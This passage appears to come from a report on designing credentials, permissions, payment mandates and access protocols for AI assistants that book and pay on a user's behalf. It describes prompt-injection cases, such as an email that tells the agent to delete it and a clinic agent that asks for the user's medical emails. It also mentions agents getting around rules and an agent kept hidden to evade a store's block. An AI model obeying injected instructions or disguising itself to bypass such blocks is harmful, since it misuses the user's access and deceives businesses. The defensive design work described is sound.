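A *key-bound token* works only with a private key. In DPoP, an OAuth extension for this purpose, the assistant creates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps to itself. The authorization server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. With each request, the assistant sends a short statement, signed with the private key, that contains the web address, the time and a number used only once. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token can't sign a new statement, and an old statement won't work for a different request. Storing the private key in special hardware makes it much harder for malicious software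 to copy.

Key binding is well worth having, but it doesn't prevent misuse by the assistant itself. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUDP* that the assistant still holds everything it needs to use the account repeatedly. An attacker who takes control of the assistant through prompt injection doesn't need to steal the token, because the assistant will sign whatever requests the attacker wants.

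### Keeping secrets with an intermediary

Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agent. Yu and colleagues call the usual practice "authorization by exposure" because the agent can act only if it holds a secret that it could leak. They cite an audit that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must not have access to credentials. Meta's Muse already follows this rule.

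*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey published in November, describes two research systems that do this. Both depend on the agent being unable to bypass the intermediary.

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, a system that sits between the agent and the user's services. The agent gets a session token that only MiniScope accepts. When the agent tries to read Ana's calendar, MiniScope checks whether she has granted that permission and, if so, forwards the request with her real credentials. If she hasn't, MiniScope prompts her to allow the access once, for the session or always, or to refuse it.

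In one example, an email invitation to a film night also contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, but MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete messages, so the user can see that something is wrong. In tests with made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the time users need to answer permission requests. An attack can still succeed if it needs only permissions that the user has already granted.

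SUDP, the protocol by Yu and colleagues, ties approval to one exact operation. The agent *proposes* the operation, the user approves it on a trusted device, and a *custodian*, which keeps the secret in encrypted form, carries it out. Suppose the two agents have settled on $75. Ana's phone shows the clinic, Thursday at 17:00 and $75. When she approves, the phone signs this value:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

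Here *o* is the full description of the operation, *r* is a random number that the custodian accepts only once, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining pieces of data. The label is fixed text that prevents anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. If the agent changes $75 to $85 after Ana approves, H(*o*) changes, so β changes and her signature no longer matches. If the agent submits the same approval twice, the custodian rejects the second copy because it has already accepted *r*.

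Ana's approval also produces the key that unlocks the stored secret, so someone who stole the custodian's files could not read it. The custodian uses the secret to make the booking and gives the agent only the result.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection against an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. The proofs don't cover a hacked phone. They also assume that the screen shows Ana the complete operation, because her signature gives little protection if she hasn't seen the price.

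The cryptography adds less than a millisecond per call, but interrupting Ana for approvals is a bigger burden. SUDP suits a single clear operation like the final booking much better than the bargaining before it, where she would have to sign every message. It allows standing approvals for repeated, low-risk actions such as reading an inbox, but the agent then acts without asking her each time, and the protection becomes more like MiniScope's. A sensible design might use standing approvals for calendar lookups and a separate signature for the booking.

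### The confused deputy

Hiding a credential prevents theft, but someone can still trick the assistant into misusing it. Security researchers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that is led to use its legitimate access for someone else.

Deville illustrates the problem with a case from the computer scientist Alan Karp about a backup service. In a simplified version, Alice asks the service to copy file X over file Y, which she is allowed to change. The service has broad permissions because it works for many customers. If Alice names file Z instead of Y, and Z belongs to someone else, the service may overwrite it. Alice has no permission to change Z, but the service does and uses it to carry out her request.

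Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if it has access to her email. Suppose the clinic's agent writes that it needs her last ten emails from her doctor to confirm the appointment. If the assistant sends them, every credential check can succeed, because the token is genuine, the key is correct, and Ana has allowed the assistant to read and send email. MiniScope would forward the request if she had already granted both permissions. SUDP would do better if sending an email required a signature, because Ana would see the recipient and the attachments before she approved.

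Karp's remedy is for whoever gives the order to supply the permission with it. Alice would give the backup service one token to read X and another to write to Y. The service would use only those tokens, so naming Z would achieve nothing. Similarly, Ana's assistant could start the physiotherapy task with access to her free times and the clinic's booking system, but not to her email.

But nobody can predict every permission a task will need. In Deville's example, an agent books a rental car to match a flight, then the flight becomes unavailable and the agent has to cancel the car. Permission to cancel any booking would have been too broad, and the user couldn't have named this booking before it existed. One solution is for the rental company to issue a credential at booking that allows only that agent to cancel only that car. Ana's clinic could do the same for her appointment.

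Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Ana's assistant might need to read her doctor's referral letter to choose the right kind of session, and it needs to write to the clinic to book it. With both permissions, it can send the clinic the whole letter. Removing either permission would prevent the booking, so something has to check what the assistant writes.

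## Limiting what the credentials allow

The sample token for Ana's booking doesn't limit the price or appointment date, so it would also allow a $110 session in January. Enforcing her conditions requires rules that a program can check and the model can't change.

### From an instruction to rules

If Ana makes her request on Monday, December 7, the rule checker could run this function on every booking (`b`) that the assistant proposes:

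```python
def allowed(b):
    return (b.action == "create_appointment"
        and b.service == "physiotherapy"
        and b.clinic in approved_clinics
        and b.currency == "USD"
        and b.total_cents <= 9000
        and b.start.date() <= date(2026, 12, 17)
        and b.start.weekday() < 5       # Monday to Friday
        and b.start.hour >= 16)
```

These are hard limits on the type of action, the recipient, the amount and the date. Ana would also like a clinic near home and someone who knows about knees, but she would trade some of one for more of the other. The model can weigh these preferences when it ranks the bookings that pass the check. A designer could turn "near home" into "within 5 km", but the code would then reject an excellent clinic 5.2 km away. It makes sense to turn a condition into a hard limit only if Ana would want the assistant to stop, or at least ask her,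 before breaking it.

Even the hard limits lose something in translation:

| Ana's words | What the code checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Physiotherapy" | The clinic's label for the service | Whether this kind of session suits her knee |
| "At most $90" | The total on the clinic's bill | A $40 fee for cancelling late |
| "Within ten days" | A calendar date | Whether she meant working days |
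| "After 16:00" | The hour in the clinic's time zone | Whether she can get there from work by 16:05 |

Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that generate such rules: ShieldAgent, which extracts logical rules from policy documents, and Conseca, which derives them from context that the designer has marked as trusted. They point out that a rule can refer only to things the system can observe, and that it protects the user only if the translation kept the intended restriction. A model could draft Ana's rules, but it should use her message alone, before it reads anything from a clinic. Ordinary code should then show her the result. The assistant can safely tighten a limit later by itself, but loosening one should require Ana's approval, as it does in a system called Progent.

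The checker also needs reliable values. If the model fills in `total_cents` from the clinic's offer, it might enter 7500 when the offer was for $110, and the check would pass. ToolFence, another system in the survey, checks both sensitive values and where they came from. For a price, the best source is a bill the clinic has signed.

### Passing on fewer powers with macaroons

If Ana's assistant asks a scheduling agent to find free appointments, that agent needs to look up the clinic's slots but not to book one. *Attenuation* means passing on a credential with fewer powers than one's own.

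With many types of token, the assistant would have to ask the authorization server for a weaker copy. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced *macaroons*, tokens that let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a fixed-length code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code and the message.

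Suppose the clinic's booking system issues a macaroon to Ana's assistant. It picks an identifier, `id`, and computes a chain of codes with a secret `key` that it never shares:

```
sig0 = HMAC(key,  id)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "patient = 4821")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "action is look_up_slots or create_appointment")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "appointment date <= 2026-12-17")
```

Each code serves as the key for the next one. The assistant receives `id`, the three restrictions in plain text, and `sig3`, but not the earlier codes. Before it hands the search to the scheduling agent, it adds two restrictions of its own:

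```
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "action is look_up_slots")
sig5 = HMAC(sig4, "time now < 2026-12-07 10:00 UTC")
```

The scheduling agent gets `id`, all five restrictions and `sig5`. When it sends a request, the clinic starts from its secret key, recomputes the chain from the listed restrictions and compares the result with `sig5`. If they match, the clinic checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

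If a malicious message persuades the scheduling agent to book something, the agent could delete the fourth restriction from the list. The clinic would then compute HMAC(`sig3`, fifth restriction), which doesn't equal `sig5`. To produce the code the clinic expects, the agent would need `sig3`, which it could get only by working backwards through HMAC twice. Adding "action is create_appointment" to the end wouldn't help either, because the request would still have to satisfy the fourth restriction.

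The added restrictions bind the scheduling agent but not Ana's assistant, which still has `sig3`. The cryptography also can't ensure that the assistant chose the right restrictions. If the assistant omits the fourth one, the scheduling agent can book appointments. And a basic macaroon is a bearer token, with the same risk of theft as any other.

Only the clinic can verify this macaroon, because only the clinic has the key. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues explain in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that signed certificates would let other organisations check the chain, but would require more computation. The clinic can read the restrictions in either design, so Ana's $90 limit should not be one of them. If the assistant presented a macaroon with "price <= 90" while looking up slots, it would reveal her maximum before the bargaining began.

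Bucci and colleagues argue in their early draft that forbidding an agent to pass on its powers, as some designers prefer, makes systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate can still share its whole credential or forward the other agent's requests as its own, and the log then doesn't show who did what. They add that language-model agents are known to get around rules to finish a task. The argument seems right for Ana's assistant, because giving the scheduling agent a weak macaroon is much safer than sharing a strong one. A ban may still make sense for the power to spend money, if the assistant never holds the payment secret and so can't share it.

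### Signed payment mandates

A *mandate* is a signed statement of what the user has authorised the assistant to buy or agree to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is built on mandates. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The current version appears to be 0.2, which the FIDO Alliance says added support for purchases an agent makes while the user is away.

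AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates for each purchase. The *checkout mandate* covers what the assistant may buy, and the seller checks it. The *payment mandate* covers the payment, and the companies that handle the money check it. Each can be *open*, which means that it sets limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or *closed*, which means that it approves one particular purchase. If Ana is at work while her assistant bargains, the process goes like this:

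1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate, with the acceptable clinics and services, and an open payment mandate, with the $90 limit.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows both to Ana. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Both contain the assistant's public key, so nobody else can use them.
3. The assistant and the clinic's agent settle on $75. The clinic signs a checkout, a bill that lists the session and the price.
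4. The assistant fills in the two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its private key.
5. Ana's *credential provider*, for example her digital wallet, checks the closed payment mandate against her limits. It then releases a payment token.
6. The clinic checks the closed checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate. Each sends back a signed receipt.

If Ana is available at the end, she can see the $75 bill and approve the closed mandates herself, which makes the open ones unnecessary.

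A hash ties the payment to one purchase, much as SUDP ties an approval to one operation. The closed payment mandate contains this value:

transaction_id = H(the checkout signed by the clinic)

If the clinic later raises the price, it has to sign a new checkout, which the old mandate doesn't match. The same check stops a thief from using Ana's mandate to pay for something else. A second hash ties each closed mandate to the open one it relies on, so the assistant can't later pair a purchase with a more permissive mandate.

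AP2 allows the signature in step 2 to come from the company that provides the agent, instead of from Ana's own key, if the other parties trust that company. The mandate then shows only that the provider vouched for Ana's approval, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with the provider.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits an open payment mandate can contain, including the amount, payee, payment method and date. Two of them are easy to get wrong for Ana. The date limit applies to the payment, not the appointment, so the assistant could pay on December 9 for a session in January and stay within the limit. The amount limit is in cents, so $90 becomes 9000, but the page's example gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents. The page gives no unit for the separate limit on total spending, and its example looks like dollars. A developer who assumed cents for both might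 enter a $90 budget as 9000 and allow the assistant to spend $9,000.

The checkout mandate doesn't solve the date problem by itself, because it identifies acceptable items by product code. That works for shoes, but a clinic may use one code for every 45-minute session, whatever the day. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so someone could add one for appointment times, though clinics would have to support it. If a seller can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's conditions, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the seller to require the user to return and confirm it.

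Splitting the mandates gives Ana some privacy, because the clinic receives the checkout mandate while the $90 limit goes to the payment companies. However, AP2 allows a seller to be its own payment processor. If the clinic were, it would see her limit when the payment arrived. That would be too late to affect the $75 price, but it could affect what the clinic asks for next time.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented and that any agent could be an attacker, so it aims to limit the damage. The limits don't make the assistant a better shopper. An attacker who controlled Ana's assistant could still make it accept $90 for a $60 session, but not $110, which is over her limit.

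### Spending caps and parallel bookings

A *spending cap* is the simplest limit on money. Newsroom America's summary of the November 17 launch of Task mode in Google's Gemini assistant lists spending caps among the safeguards but gives no amounts. In the United States, Task mode can pay by card using tokens from Visa and Mastercard (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026). Users there can also review Gemini's purchases on a new Agents page in Google Wallet, which helps them notice overspending after it has happened. Rao and AssembleDebug found the page in Wallet's web version but not yet in the Android app (*Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, 2026).

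A user can't judge a spending limit without knowing whether it applies to each purchase or to the total. Suppose Ana's assistant contacts two clinics at the same time, and one offers a session for $60 and the other for $55. The assistant checks each price separately against her $90 limit. Both pass, so it books both appointments, and Ana owes $115.

Keeping a running total isn't enough to prevent this if the software checks the total first and updates it later:

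| Moment | $60 booking | $55 booking | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total: $0 | Reads the total: $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0 + 60 ≤ 90, so it passes | 0 + 55 ≤ 90, so it passes | $0 |
| 3 | Books and adds $60 | Books and adds $55 | $115 |

The remedy is to reserve the money before committing to anything. A *ledger*, which is a record kept by ordinary code, holds the budget *B*, the amount already spent *S* and the amount reserved *R*. A booking at price *a* may go ahead only if

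S + R + a ≤ B

and the ledger must test this and add *a* to *R* as a single step that no other request can interrupt. The $60 request arrives first, so *R* becomes 60. For the $55 request, the ledger computes 0 + 60 + 55 = 115, which is more than 90, and refuses. If the first clinic confirms, the $60 moves from *R* to *S*. If the booking fails, the ledger releases the money, and the assistant can try the other clinic.

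*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a protocol for company payments. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly budget remains. Each is within the per-payment limit, but the ledger handles them one after the other and reserves money for only one. The system issues a credential for a payment only after the reservation succeeds. That credential works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. The paper comes from employees of ChainIT, which sells such a system, and gives no measurements of how well it performs. The argument for reserving first doesn't depend on their product, because payments that are each within the remaining budget can still exceed it together.

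If the clinic's system stops responding after the assistant has sent the booking, the booking may or may not have gone through. Blackburn and colleagues treat this as an unknown state, in which the software must find out what happened before it sends anything again. Ana's ledger should keep the $60 reserved until then. Otherwise the assistant could book the $55 session and then find that the first booking had also gone through.

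Reserving money has drawbacks too. The $60 clinic got the booking over a cheaper one only because its request arrived first, so the assistant should finish comparing offers before it reserves money. A budget also can't detect every duplicate. If the two clinics had charged $40 each, the $80 total would have been within budget, and Ana would still have had one appointment too many. The ledger should therefore reserve "one physiotherapy session" as well as the money.

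AP2 only partly solves the problem of parallel purchases. An assistant must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. That rule would keep Ana from paying twice, but only if the assistant's own software follows it. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the assistant's key, which is sensible as long as the model can't access the key.

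To enforce AP2's limit on total spending, which is intended for mandates the agent can reuse, someone must add up earlier payments. The two clinics may use different payment processors, and neither processor would have a record of the other's payment. Ana's wallet would have a record of both, so it is probably the best place to keep the running total.

Separate budgets for each recipient can cause the same overspending more slowly. According to the documentation of Dakota, a payments service, each payee under its spending rules has its own budget, so adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend even though nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. If Ana approved five clinics at $90 each without such a ceiling, her assistant could spend $450.

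### Expiry and revocation

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish its task, and the sample mandates last one hour. An hour might be enough to settle a price but not to wait for a cancellation at a busy clinic. For a longer search, Ana's assistant could keep a limited credential for looking up slots and ask for a new payment mandate when it finds a slot. She would have to approve more often, but a stolen payment mandate would be useful for much less time.

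*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential before it expires. It works only if the services that accept the credential find out. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a valid signature and a future expiry date don't prove that nobody has revoked the credential since. A service can ask the issuer each time, or it can rely on a recent signed list of which credentials are still valid, provided that

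time now − time of the list ≤ the maximum age allowed

A revoked credential might continue to work until the list reaches its maximum age. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a list for small, reversible payments to known recipients but require a live check for large or irreversible ones. Ana's clinic could similarly accept an older list when the assistant looks up slots and ask the issuer before taking a booking.

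The powers that Ana's assistant has passed on are harder to withdraw. If the clinic blocks the `id` of the assistant's macaroon, the scheduling agent's copy also stops working, because it has the same `id`. The clinic can block the scheduling agent alone if the assistant included a unique number among the restrictions it added and the clinic checks a list of blocked numbers. If the tokens were issued separately, Ana might remove her assistant's access while the scheduling agent's token kept working until it expired, unless the server had recorded that it came from the assistant's token.

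An agent can also receive its powers from more than one source. Suppose Ana's assistant and her partner's assistant have both authorised the same scheduling agent to look up slots at the clinic. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that represents such arrangements as a graph, with each delegation as a link. Revoking one link doesn't cut off a shared agent if another independent path of authorisation remains valid, so the agent can keep working under her partner's permission after Ana withdraws hers. But Ana might think she has cut the agent off completely. The screen where she revokes access should show which agents still have it and through whom. The remaining path should also carry only the powers her partner granted, so that the agent can no longer look at Ana's own appointments.

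Revocation doesn't undo what an agent has already done. When Ana writes "stop, I've found somewhere else", the scheduling agent may be in the middle of a request, and the clinic may already have recorded a booking. Zhou and Zhang warn that delegated agents can continue after the plan has changed, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome was unknown. The assistant should tell the scheduling agent to stop, check what the clinic has recorded and only then release the reserved money. It may also have to cancel an appointment, which it can't do if Ana has revoked all its access. A separate permission to cancel this one booking should therefore last longer than the permission to make it.

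## Signing in at businesses that may refuse agents

The clinic can turn away Ana's assistant even if she has given it a carefully limited credential. The credential proves that she consented, but the clinic owns the booking system and can decide who may use it.

### Why a business might refuse

Businesses may refuse agents partly because of the risk of fraud. When an unfamiliar program appears in a customer's account, the business can't easily tell whether the customer or a thief sent it. Programs can also create far more traffic than people do. Ana might check the clinic's free times twice a day, but an assistant waiting for a cancellation could check every minute.

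Businesses may also refuse agents to protect their revenue. Shops earn money from advertisements and from persuading customers to buy something more expensive, and both may work less well if the customer never sees the page. Neely (2026) warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that if agents compare offers in seconds, a business could be left only fulfilling orders while the agent "owns the customer relationship". Ana's clinic might want to speak to her directly, to ask about her knee or to sell her a course of six sessions.

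Ana may want a representative for that reason. An assistant can compare several clinics and spare her any embarrassment over turning down the six sessions. If every business admitted only its own agent, she would always deal with software that works for the business. A business can handle heavy traffic or missed appointments without banning agents, by limiting how often an agent may check or by asking for a deposit. Lost advertising is harder to replace, so businesses' and users' interests probably conflict most there.

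### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. According to Judge Milan Smith's appeals court opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and repeated this afterwards. Much of the dispute concerned the *user-agent string*, text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the agent was active and let Amazon block it. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling.

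Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an agent that continues to enter accounts on a website that prohibits agents may break the law even with the user's permission.

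The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction on August 4. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Comet browser runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. Judge Smith concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

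Earlier cases were of little help to the court. Amazon relied on one that a company lost after it kept sending messages through Facebook when Facebook had told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. In another case, a browser extension only recorded data that Facebook was already sending to its users, but Comet's agent appears to do more than collect data passively.

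Defenders of users' choice welcomed the ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's law blog, repeats a description of Chesney's order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

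But the ruling is narrow. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, it depends on the meaning of the word "accesses", so it doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a website's ban. It also depends on Comet running on the user's machine. Google's remote browser runs on a computer the user doesn't own, so a court might decide that the provider is the one accessing the website.

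Businesses can still set rules in their terms of service, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that they may rely more on those terms. That could be worse for users, because if the law treats Ana as the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking its terms, and the business could close her account.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something contradicted by evidence from its own servers, writes Constantin (2026)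 in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Because the ruling rests on a description of how Comet works, new evidence about the servers could matter a great deal.

Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store by September 21, weeks after Muse launched. The August ruling didn't prevent this, because it removed an order against Perplexity without requiring Amazon to let any agent in.

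If the clinic blocks Ana's assistant, the assistant shouldn't pretend to be a person using a browser. That would deceive the clinic, and Ana could lose her account. The assistant can tell her what happened and either let her finish the booking herself or try another clinic.

### Patients' agents at American health systems

Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, says that patients' agents are coming and that health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

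The case for blocking is stronger here than at a shop. A patient's account may contain medical records, and an assistant that makes several bookings just in case takes appointments from other patients. An agent built by the health system could avoid some of these problems, since the records would stay inside the system and the designers could limit how many appointments it holds. But its principal would be the health system, so it would have little reason to tell Ana that a clinic across the street charges $20 less. She would also have to deal with a different agent at every clinic.

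A third option is to admit patients' agents with limits. The clinic could show its free times to any agent but accept bookings only from agents whose users have signed in. This requires a standard way for the clinic to publish its rules and for agents to follow them.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

Sierra and Meta announced such a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", on October 6, 2026. Other early backers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra and Meta both stand to gain from it, since Meta needs businesses to admit Muse and Sierra sells companies the agents that would answer. In *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Sierra describes such agents as every company's future "digital front door" and announces a funding round that values the company at $30 billion.

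Poppy's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, describes a situation in which either the company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the user and can do anything the user can. Companies then try to detect agents, while agents try to avoid detection. Poppy lets a company grant partial access instead. In the site's hotel example, any agent can search for rooms, but it can see reservations only after the user signs in, and it needs the user's approval to book.

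A company that takes part publishes a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address on its website, and the assistant reads this first. Part of the file for Ana's clinic might look like this in version 1.0:

```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": {
    "name": "Example Clinic",
    "domain": "clinic.example"
  },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "appointments:read": "See your appointments",
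      "appointments:write": "Book, move and cancel appointments"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "appointments:read": { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
      "appointments:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The hints show whether a permission allows changes and whether it involves personal data. Here the clinic marks booking as irreversible because a late cancellation costs $40. The full file also lists the clinic's programming interfaces and the address of the clinic's agent, if it has one.

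The October draft's example includes a check against fake websites. The file names the server where the user signs in, and that server publishes a list of the websites it works for. The assistant checks that the website it is dealing with is on that list. Without this check, a fake clinic could send Ana to the real clinic's sign-in page and then collect the token.

The visit begins with a *session* in which nobody has signed in. As a guest, an agent can ask about things like stock or a returns policy, as Dina (2026) describes in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. At this stage, Ana's assistant could ask for prices and free times without telling the clinic who she is.

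To book, the assistant sends Ana to the clinic's own page, where she signs in through OAuth and chooses whether the assistant may view her account, make changes or both. A company can also let the agent sign in with the user's email and password. That suits companies with older systems, but it reintroduces the risk of a leaked password. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the October draft that keeps such secrets away from the language model. The software also gives the user a different identifier at each company, so two clinics can't match their records by comparing identifiers.

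The same session covers the company's programming interface, its website and its agent. Ana's assistant could look up appointment slots through the interface, ask the clinic's agent which staff treat knees, and fill in the last form in a browser. The browser proves which session it belongs to, and the clinic applies Ana's permissions to every page. This helps close the gap that South identified for agents that click through web pages. In conversations, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

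Access lasts until Ana or the clinic revokes it. This is convenient for repeat visits, but she could easily forget about an assistant she authorised for one appointment.

### Version 1.0 and its adoption

The protocol went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. Sierra announced version 1.0 on November 13, and the protocol's own record of changes dates it November 14. The Korean-language article *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026) identifies four main changes:

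- Companies can start with basic functions and add others in stages.
- The protocol makes better use of existing standards.
- Companies can give agents more guidance and receive feedback from them.
- Industries can add features through *extensions* without changing the core. Shopify helped write one for commerce.

The permissions in the 1.0 sample file are also more specific than those in the October draft. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, reports that the draft let users choose only between read-only and write access, with finer limits to come later. The sample has separate permissions for orders and for saved addresses. However, the company still decides which permissions to offer. In the clinic's file above, booking and cancelling share one permission, so Ana can't allow booking without also allowing cancelling. The file doesn't include her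 $90 limit either, which would still depend on her rule checker or a payment mandate.

The number of published files is a poor guide to how many work with version 1.0. Park reports that more than 100 companies have joined as design partners, that every Shopify store publishes a file automatically, and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But when Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on November 17, all four files used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used any of them. This problem may be brief, since the final version was only days old.

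Three companies that Sierra presents as adopters of the protocol are at different stages. Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances and request transfers, which still have to pass the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and existing bookings, but is still developing a way to complete a purchase inside the conversation. Synchrony, which offers consumer credit, is only exploring how it might use the protocol.

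Signed approvals, payments tied to an approval, and push notifications are still on the roadmap. Signed approvals matter most for Ana's booking. The clinic can require her approval, but version 1.0 gives it no standard signed proof that she approved Thursday at 17:00 for $75. If the assistant reported an approval she never gave, the clinic might not find out until she complained.

Charles has implemented an extension that comes close to a solution. The company proposes an action, the user approves that exact version, and the company carries it out at most once. SUDP similarly ties an approval to one operation, though Charles built the extension for the October draft.

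The lack of push notifications is less serious but still inconvenient. If the physiotherapist fell ill, the assistant would learn of it only when it next checked, unless the clinic contacted Ana some other way.

### How Poppy relates to other protocols

Several other protocols connect agents to businesses, and their names make them sound more alike than they are. The comparison by poppy.md, *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), sorts them by the problem that each one addresses. Four of them could be useful in Ana's booking:

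| Protocol | Main backers | Question it answers | In Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra and Meta | What has this user allowed the agent to do here? | Ana lets the assistant book appointments |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Which tools and data can the AI use? | The assistant calls the clinic's slot search |
| Agent2Agent | Google, now a Linux Foundation project | How do two agents exchange messages? | The two agents discuss times and prices |
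| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Does this request really come from that agent? | The clinic checks that the request comes from Ana's assistant |

A business could use all four, though they overlap in practice. Poppy has its own format for conversations with a company's agent, so it partly competes with Agent2Agent. Its purpose is similar to that of Visa's protocol, but it works differently, and a business may have to check both. Stripe and Shopify support both, perhaps because they see them as complementary or don't yet know which will become the standard.

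Decagon and Instinct launched PACT, a direct competitor to Poppy that also deals with users' consent, on the same day Sierra and Meta announced Poppy. Instinct was also one of Poppy's early partners, and poppy.md now describes PACT as a contribution to Poppy's working group, "at least on paper". A single standard would save clinics a lot of work but give more influence to whoever controls it.

### Who controls access

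Neely likes the protocol's basic design but thinks it will give some parties too much power, starting with those who set the default permissions. Most people accept what a screen recommends. If the clinic's page preselects both viewing and changing, many patients will grant both, even if they only wanted to check a date. A better default would grant only the access the current task needs, and the assistant would ask again if it needed more.

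Neely warns that a company that can see many sessions could learn patterns of demand that no single business can see, which would help it target advertising and charge customers different prices. Separate identifiers make it harder for clinics to combine their records about Ana, but they don't hide anything from the provider of her assistant, which may handle her errands at every business she deals with. With Muse, that provider is Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. A company like Sierra that runs agents for hundreds of businesses might also see many sessions, depending on its contracts with them.

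Small providers worry instead that businesses will refuse their agents. The specification is open, and Charles' software shows that an outside developer can implement it, but each company decides which agents to admit. A clinic with no technical staff might accept Muse and two or three other well-known agents and leave the rest blocked. Neely suggests that businesses ask whether an agent without certification can still reach them. Blocking could also hurt Ana, because an assistant from a small provider without advertisers might serve her better than one that every clinic recognises.

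Clinics could reduce this problem by admitting any agent to the guest session and basing further access on the user's sign-in and the agent's behaviour. They would probably still want to know more about an unfamiliar agent before letting it change appointments. Neely advises businesses to ask what it will cost to be reachable and whether someone else can change the default terms without notice. A free standard could still become expensive for a small clinic if its patients arrive through a few large assistants that start charging for introductions.

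## Deciding how far to trust another agent

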